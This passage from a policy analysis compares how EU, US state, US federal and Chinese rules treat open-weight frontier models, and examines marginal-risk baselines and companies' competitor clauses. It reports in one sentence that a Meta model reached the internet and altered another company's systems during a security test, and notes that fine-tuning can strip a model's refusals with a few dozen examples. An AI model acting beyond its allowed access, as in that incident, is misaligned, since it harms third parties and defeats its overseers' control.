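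Measures 4.1 and 4.2 require an acceptable result but let each company set its own criteria for what is acceptable. Suppose two companies each estimate that their new model would cause five extra successful attacks a year. If the first has set its limit at one attack a year, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, while the second can release its model if it has set its limit at ten. Both have followed the measures if they have justified their criteria.

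The AI Office could object that a limit of ten is too high, since the criteria have to be appropriate and the developer has to show how they keep the risk acceptable. But the Code contains no figure or reference model that the Office could cite, so it would have to defend a limit of its own. The survey of building-code officials in the previous section suggests that officials are often reluctant to do this.

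The criteria also start from what a model can do. For four risks, signatories must define measurable capability tiers, to which they may add estimates of risk. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. A company might set a tier at the point where a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. An API model and an open-weight model with that ability would both reach the tier, even though filters might stop most misuse of the API model.

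The form of deployment matters at the next step, when the developer decides which safeguards the tier requires and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for people bypassing or disabling the safeguards, and for the model becoming more capable after the assessment. An open-weight developer should need a wider margin for both reasons. The Code lets the developer decide how wide the margin is, so a company that underestimates future retraining could pass its own test too easily.

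Measure 4.2 also includes remedies that don't work once the weights are public, such as withdrawing or recalling the model. It partly addresses this by requiring developers to act before release if they can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. The measure's effectiveness for open-weight models therefore depends almost entirely on that forecast.

The drafters have not explained in detail why the chapter sets no common limit. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs describe nine months of drafting with feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, and mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the drafters refined the measures after feedback on the second draft.

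The chairs expected the Commission to fill in more of the detail. They wanted the AI Office to publish ongoing guidance on how to comply, and they recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The guidance could include sample tiers or a minimum acceptable safety margin. The AI Office also receives the companies' reports almost unredacted, so it can notice when one developer accepts far more risk than the others.

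### The marking Code has a clearer test of equivalence

A newer, voluntary EU code comes closer to an outcome-based standard, though for a much simpler problem. It covers a duty in Article 50 of the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Their marking methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version of the code on 10 June 2026.

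The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) normally requires two layers of marking for images, audio and video. One is digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file about where it came from. The other is a watermark, a hidden signal in the content itself. Measure 1.1 also contains an equivalence clause, which lets signatories use other techniques in future, possibly just one, if they can prove that these achieve "at least the same, if not superior" performance on the four qualities.

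The clause settles several matters that recital (f) leaves open. It specifies which qualities the new technique must match and requires the company to convince the national authorities that supervise the market. The evidence should come from recognised tests and benchmarks. A company doesn't have to show that its technique is cheaper. It can also offset a weakness in one technique with a strength in another, because the code's assessment covers all of the company's marking techniques together.

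The code is vague about some of the performance it requires. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates in detecting marked content and test whether the marks survive cropping, compression and deliberate removal, but the code sets no numerical threshold for either. It applies no quantitative measure to effectiveness, which depends on whether people understand the detection results. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities can review.

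Some of the code's exceptions depend on where the system runs. Signatories must normally protect the secret keys they use to sign metadata, but the code excuses them where the setting makes this impossible, for example in local deployment. It also accepts a single layer of marking for certain mainly instructional products that can't release their output to the outside world. This second exception is based on the outcome, since an image that never leaves a closed machine can't deceive the public. The exception for signing keys accepts weaker protection where stronger protection isn't possible, so an equivalence standard for dangerous capabilities would have to avoid exceptions of that sort or require other measures to compensate.

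The equivalence clause came late in the drafting. According to the National Law Review, the first draft of December 2025 made several layers of marking mandatory in all cases, while the final version made some measures optional and allowed alternative techniques. The drafters therefore relaxed the prescribed means but kept the four qualities, which the Act required. The Act contains no such list for the Safety and Security chapter. Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't name qualities for comparing safeguards.

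Testers can also check marking directly, by cropping or compressing thousands of marked images and counting how many a detector still recognises. The marking code is a good model for writing an equivalence clause, but a version for systemic risk would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as uplift studies and attempts to break the safeguards, because nobody can test a safeguard against thousands of real biological attacks.

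The European Commission warns companies that don't sign the marking code that different national authorities will assess their methods individually. One authority could accept a watermark that another rejects. For developers of general-purpose models, the AI Office is the only judge, so decisions about their safeguards should be more consistent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The rules become enforceable for existing models only in 2027, according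 to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

Some signatories prepared by publishing their own accounts of compliance. Two days before the powers took effect, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Such an account is useful to outsiders, but the company chooses what to include.

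The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A second set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of the second set, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

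The safety requests mostly concern procedures that the Code prescribes. That is a sensible place to start, because an official can establish whether outside evaluators tested a model much more easily than whether its remaining risk is acceptable. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which would give it its own evidence about the outcome. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

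To accept alternative methods, the AI Office needs staff who can judge them. When the chapter came out, its chairs called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that existing employees faced constant urgent deadlines. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Each company that proposes its own safeguards gives the staff another argument to examine. The experience of New Zealand's building authorities shows the risk of officials approving methods that they aren't equipped to assess.

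The AI Office chairs a Taskforce of signatories, which aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. The Commission has also started to publish detailed guidance on interpreting the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), published on 28 October, analyses the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist.

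As of early December 2026, neither the AI Office nor the Taskforce appears to have published similar guidance on recital (f), Measure 6.2 or alternative adequate means. An open-weight developer that wanted to use data filtering instead of monitoring would have to prepare its case without knowing what evidence the AI Office would accept.

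## Do laws exempt open models or hold them to the same target?

A law can treat open-weight models differently in two ways, which people often confuse. It can exempt developers from a duty because of how they license their models, or it can set an equivalence rule, which keeps the duty but lets them fulfil it by other means. For example, if a law requires developers to monitor users, an exemption frees open-weight developers from that requirement, while an equivalence rule requires them to show that their models pose no more risk than monitored ones.

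For most safety duties, the main laws on highly capable models require much the same procedures of every developer above a certain size, whether or not its models are open, but set no limit on the risk that may remain. The exemptions for open models mostly concern paperwork, although the US government appears to have left open-weight models out of its safety reviews altogether.

### What the AI Act's exemption covers

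Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to document how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to use it properly. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the Act's text as of July 2026, developers of qualifying open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or the information for companies. *Article 54* also exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. A representative has to resign and inform the AI Office if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, so this exemption removes a possible source of warnings to the authorities.

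The exemption treats publishing a model as roughly equivalent to documenting it. Under the Act's explanatory notes, including Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, a developer that publishes its weights, architecture and usage information counts as already transparent. The developer must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. But publication only partly replaces the missing documents, since an outsider can test the weights and still not learn what the developer's own tests found.

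The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain the model free of charge, use it, change it and pass it on. Licences that allow only research use, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users, don't qualify. The developer may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups.

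In the same guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepts identity checks on people who download a model. But the exemption also requires a licence that lets recipients share their copies, so a developer that forbids sharing loses the exemption. If the model has no systemic risk, the developer then only has to provide some extra documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

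Charging money can also end the exemption. The Commission won't exempt a model that is free for academics but not for companies, or one that people can get only by buying a support contract. It also won't exempt a model offered only on the developer's own website if the site charges for access or carries advertising. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data only to keep the model secure. Optional paid services don't count, so a company can give away its weights and sell a premium version.

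These conditions have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Two developers could publish equally capable models, and only one would qualify for the exemption because the other charged businesses for a licence. An equivalence rule would treat both models alike because they pose the same risk.

### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

An open-source licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from any of these rules. Its developer must produce the documentation, meet the safety duties in Article 55 and, if based abroad, appoint a representative. These duties apply however the model is deployed, because the guidelines treat it as "placed on the market" whether the developer opens an API, uploads the weights to a public site or copies them onto a customer's own machines.

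A developer whose model exceeds the Act's computing threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in this category by presenting evidence that its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. It counts safeguards towards the developer's duty to reduce systemic risk, but the developer must still assess that risk and keep it under control.

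Suppose a developer filters its training data and produces a model with almost no knowledge of pathogens that otherwise matches the best models available. The model would probably still fall into the systemic-risk category, because it is among the most advanced overall. The developer could use the filtering as evidence that the remaining biological risk is low, but not to avoid the assessment. That seems right, since someone has to check whether the filtering worked before anyone can rely on it.

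The category is also a poor guide to absolute risk, because the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time. Two years from now, a developer whose model only matched today's best could argue that it was not at the frontier, even if the model would help an attacker just as much as today's best does. The Commission could reject the argument or designate the model on other grounds, but the Act has no fixed reference model to keep the standard from drifting.

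In the guidelines, the Commission also suggests that developers that haven't signed the Code of Practice submit a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to test their models. An open-weight developer could use such an analysis to explain why it replaced one safeguard with another. But it would still need evidence of the remaining risk, because a comparison of measures doesn't establish how much risk either set leaves.

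### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

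Very few people who modify a model will reach the one-third threshold. Training compute is typically proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. To reach the threshold without changing the model's size, someone would need about a third as much data as the developer used, or about 5 trillion words for a model trained on 15 trillion. The UK AI Security Institute found that removing a model's refusals can take only a few dozen examples, so people who do this will almost never reach the threshold.

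The Commission calls the test "indicative", so it could in principle argue that removing the refusals changed the systemic risk significantly, however little training it took. But its *General FAQ* describes those who modify a model as providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" those above the one-third threshold. In practice, the original developer is likely to be the only one with a legal duty to plan for such changes.

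The guidelines offer some support for this division of responsibility. One reason they give for placing duties on those who extensively retrain a model is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how the retraining will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee smaller changes, and the removal of refusals is among the easiest to foresee.

If the original model did not have systemic risk, a modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original did have systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the new version.

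Customers can also retrain some models through an API, without receiving the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights a potentially important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer made the change. This could leave more responsibility with an API developer, which can also more easily inspect the retraining data and refuse the job.

### California and New York: from results to procedures

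California nearly enacted an outcome-based standard in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model, or a modified version of one, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he said it overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions.

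SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. In the final bill, this requirement covered only models and modified versions that the developer controlled, so an open-weight developer did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. This was an exemption, because the bill required nothing specific instead. But the ban on unreasonable risk still applied, and a developer that couldn't withdraw its model would have had to consider that before releasing it.

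Senator Scott Wiener called his bill SB 1047 a liability law and his next bill, SB 53, a transparency law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

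The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These numbers determine which harms a developer must consider, but they don't limit how likely such a harm may be. As under the EU's Code, each company decides how much risk to accept. If a developer sets a limit in its own framework, it must keep to that limit, but it can raise the limit later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

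SB 53's main duties apply equally to open weights. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes its weights owes the same reports as one that opens an API. A developer's framework has to cover security only for "unreleased" weights, and that duty therefore ends with publication. The Act doesn't define "unreleased", so it's unclear whether the duty covers weights a supplier has installed on a customer's machines.

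The incident-reporting rules may treat open weights more leniently by accident. Developers must report any unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. An API company would therefore have to report a death that resulted from a thief altering its weights. But changes to an open-weight model might not count as unauthorised if its licence allowed modification. The developer would still have to report the harm if it was large enough to count as a catastrophe.

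This clause lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. An open-weight developer therefore can't use it to defend a dangerous release on the grounds that a competitor's model would give the same answer.

Small companies have much lighter duties, however they deploy their models. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue could publish a frontier model without writing a risk framework, although it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model. The revenue threshold makes compliance affordable for small firms, but a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law.

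The first version of New York's RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Like SB 1047, it named a result but didn't define "unreasonable", which would have left regulators or courts to decide how much risk was too much.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold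 and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Hochul's approval memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party. An open-weight developer must still report the incident, even though it may know less about it. It doesn't have to make up for the missing information, which an equivalence rule might require.

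Both states have equivalence clauses, but these cover reporting, not safeguards. California's emergency services office may let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports if it is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power for New York's new AI office. An official can compare two reporting rules by reading their deadlines and definitions, but comparing safeguards such as data filtering and user monitoring would require evidence of how well each one works.

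### Federal policy: from monitoring to selective review

In 2024 the US federal government decided against restricting open weights for the time being. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. The agency proposed that the government collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider restrictions if the added risks of open release substantially outweighed its added benefits. The government would have used this outcome-based test to choose its own policy, and developers would not have had to pass it before each release.

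The agency also wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models catching up. If a closed model could help plan a cyberattack and open models usually caught up within a year, the government would have about a year to prepare, and restrictions would work best during that time. The agency therefore recommended testing the most capable closed models, partly to get early warning of what open models might later do.

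The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a procedural approach in AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of highly capable models. The second draft, published in January 2025, recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, manage it before release and respond to misuse afterwards. The guidance is voluntary and lets developers decide how much risk to tolerate.

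By the summer of 2026 the federal government was reviewing advanced models before release. The programme is officially voluntary, and the government has published little about it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argued that companies can't really refuse, because the government could respond with export controls or other measures. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, went further and called federal practice a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime".

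MacCarthy reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, and gives Meta's Muse Spark as an example. During a security test, version 1.1, which Meta offers through an API, reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. That version would then apparently fall outside the review, even though Meta could not recall the weights if the model had the same fault.

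If MacCarthy is right about its scope, the review gives open-weight models the broadest exemption of any measure discussed here. Reviewers could still measure what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards, even though users can remove them. Some people defend such an exemption by arguing that this leaves little point in testing the safeguards, but it is only a good reason not to rely on refusals.

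### China: voluntary guidance and a possible export ban

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, not binding law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes how version 2.0 responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models and added misuse of biological, chemical and nuclear knowledge to its list of risks. Version 2.0 also introduced a risk-grading scheme that regulators in each sector were meant to adapt. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), it updates the risk classification and recommends improving technical safeguards and governance.

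A draft export ban that China's Ministry of Commerce published in October 2026 could affect open weights more directly. It would stop companies from exporting AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It could also limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. Posting weights online makes them available in every country, so a developer would probably have to remove the prohibited abilities first or keep the weights private.

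Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, while Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft ban thus gives developers some choice between limiting a model's capabilities and withholding its weights, as an outcome-based standard would. But the ban appears to depend on what a model can do, so an API developer might get no credit for filters that stop most foreign users from misusing the model.

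| Law or policy | Trigger | Treatment of open weights | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 54 | General-purpose model without systemic risk | Exempt from documentation and representation if the licence and disclosures qualify | Prescribed documents and disclosures |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Model with systemic risk | No exemption | Mostly process, with some choice of safeguards |
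| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Very large models | No duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | Result ("unreasonable risk"), plus required practices |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same main duties; security duty covers unreleased weights only | Process and disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier models in New York; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports may state what the developer can't know about modified models | Process and disclosure |
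| NTIA recommendation (2024) | Highly capable models with public weights | Monitor, with restrictions possible later | Advice to government |
| NIST AI 800-1 (2025 draft) | Highly capable models open to misuse | No general exemption | Voluntary process |
| US federal review (2026) | Advanced models | Apparently excluded | Officially voluntary review |
| China's Framework 3.0 | AI risks in general | Version 2.0 responded to the spread of open-source models | Voluntary guidance |
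| China's draft export ban | Ability to attack critical targets; possibly "world-leading" models | Publishing weights would probably count as export | Ban based on capability |

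## Is it enough that a model adds little to existing risk?

None of the laws in the previous section sets a numerical limit on the risk that may remain after a developer's safety work. Comparing a model's risk with the risk that already exists seems to avoid the need for one, but this works as a safety limit only if the existing risk is acceptable and doesn't rise with every release. Several of the rules that now use this comparison guarantee neither. If anyone can already download a model that helps people write malware, the developer of a second model with the same skills can argue that its release should go ahead because it may change very little. This argument appeals especially to open-weight developers, who can't rely on monitoring or bans.

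### The case for counting only added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) measures the marginal risk of open models against older technology, closed models or some other reference point. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. The paper cites two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. A test that shows only that a model answers dangerous questions therefore reveals little about the risk the model adds.

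Their framework has six steps, illustrated here with fraudulent emails that impersonate a victim's bank:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it might be a lone fraudster who uses a model to write the emails.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
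4. Look for evidence that open models add risk despite those defences. A filter may catch the email whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk, for instance by using AI to improve the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

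The framework doesn't always favour release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had existed for years, but people could retrain open models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop. People had already harmed victims this way.

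The finding on software flaws, from February 2024, assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date in about two years, but the weights that a developer published because of it remain available.

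Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle release decisions alone. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has foreseen. It also gives no figure for how much added risk is too much, so a regulator who adopted it would still have to choose one.

### The same model can pass or fail

The regulator would also have to choose the baseline. In an invented example, a rule lets a new open-weight model add at most 5 successes per 1,000 attempts at a certain attack. Testers remove the model's refusals and find that 20 in 1,000 attempts succeed with its help.

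| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added by the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and manuals only | 2 | 18 | Fails |
| Web search without AI | 5 | 15 | Fails |
| Best models available at the end of 2023 | 6 | 14 | Fails |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards | 8 | 12 | Fails |
| Best open-weight model already available | 18 | 2 | Passes |
| Best closed model, without its safeguards | 30 | −10 | Passes |

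The last row is misleading because hardly anyone outside the company can use the closed model without its safeguards. A developer could easily make this comparison by accident if it used a rival's published scores from tests run without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that closed models are safe, so the figure of 8 has to include attempts that get past the API's filters.

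*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, apparently another title for Chen and Alaga's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), describes two kinds of baseline. Developers can measure how much risk AI has added in total by using a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. To measure how much risk one more release would add, they need a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Both are useful, but a developer that reports "low marginal risk" without naming its baseline could mean either. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

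Tests that measure how much a model helps people usually compare the model with internet searches, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some developers instead compare their models with human performance. Even a web-search baseline can change over time, because a search engine that puts AI-written answers above its results no longer provides a baseline without AI.

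*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. It also discusses whether a company's baseline should include its own earlier models. If it does, the company can raise its own limit by releasing a riskier model. Including the models that competitors are expected to release would be worse still, since each company could justify recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless.

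### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice contains two comparative rules. The first exempts a developer from some outside checks if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as safe. The developer applies the test separately to each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for the exemption for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

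The developer starts by choosing a safe reference model. Under Appendix 2 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, this model must meet three conditions:

- It reached the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
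- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
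- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the developer has no other reason to expect one.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

If the new model passes, the developer doesn't have to commission independent evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its Model Report. If all its models pass, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either. It must still run its own tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

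The condition on safeguards is essential for open weights. Suppose a developer offers an accepted model through an API and then publishes the weights. The benchmark scores would be identical, but users could now remove the model's refusals, and the developer could no longer monitor how they use the model. Both changes could foreseeably increase the risk, so the published version should fail the test. A rule based on benchmarks alone would treat the two versions as equally safe.

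Open-weight models are the easiest for competitors to use as references because anyone can examine the weights, though a competitor may still lack necessary information, such as what was in the training data. A competitor's API model will rarely qualify as a reference because outsiders can't see its weights or most of its safeguards.

Developers might try to use each new model as the reference for the next, which is how drift arises in medical-device clearance. The Code seems to prevent this, because any reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes a model that relied on the comparison as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. But the Code doesn't expressly forbid such chains, and the AI Office could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance. Models released before July 2025 can serve as references without any assessment.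 This loophole matters less each year, because a new model can't use it if it scores noticeably higher than the reference model.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer of the newer model then has six months to find another reference or complete the checks it skipped. An API developer can add safeguards in the meantime, but people can keep copying an open-weight model during those six months.

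### When a better open model removes security duties

The second comparative rule is much simpler. Commitment 6, which contains the Code's security duties, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

The exemption mainly helps API developers and on-premises suppliers, because an open-weight developer's security duties end at publication anyway. The Code would no longer require a supplier with an older model in fifty customers' data centres to keep a register of the copies or restrict access to the machines.

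This baseline is weaker than the one in Appendix 2. The downloadable model doesn't need to have passed any assessment, so one careless release could end the security duties for every weaker model. The exemption also doesn't specify which capabilities count. A specialised model might be worse than an open model at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, so it would still be worth stealing. The Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its purpose supports comparing dangerous capabilities, but the exemption itself doesn't require this.

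The exemption is also broader than its reasoning supports. Commitment 6 covers sabotage as well as theft, and its measures include checking training data for signs of tampering. If someone tampers with a model that a hospital relies on, patients can be harmed even if a better model is available on the internet.

The exemption leaves the developer's other safety duties in place. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Code seems to permit comparisons with open models for security, but finds it less clear whether a developer may also weaken its misuse safeguards because a competitor has. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

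### What companies may do when a rival takes more risk

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks had policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models added relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk that applies when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI may then change its own requirements, but only after confirming that the risk has really changed and concluding that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026)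 still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate document on legal compliance in May.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has no safeguards. The condition about overall risk matters more, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reached the "critical" level only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two models could each help a group carry out the same attack, neither would be critical, because the group could use the other one. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law, in which a worker inhales asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue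 that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five responsible.

In April 2026 Meta replaced that policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "significantly updated and more rigorous". The framework takes an "outcomes-led approach" to thresholds and defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Thresholds based on outcomes can still involve a comparison with other models. The 2025 thresholds also started from catastrophic outcomes, but the word "uniquely" made them comparative.

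| Company and version | What it compared | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival at or near a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adjusted safeguards, under the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | Lower security for the weights |
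| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the attack could happen without Meta's model | The model might not count as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | A lower estimate of the model's added capability |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | The model might not reach a threshold |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for letting comparisons with existing risk justify deployment. It also scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

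The companies' reasoning is sensible up to a point. If a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers everything they want, an expensive filter on a second model may not prevent any attacks. Other safety rules also use comparisons, such as the European transport principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

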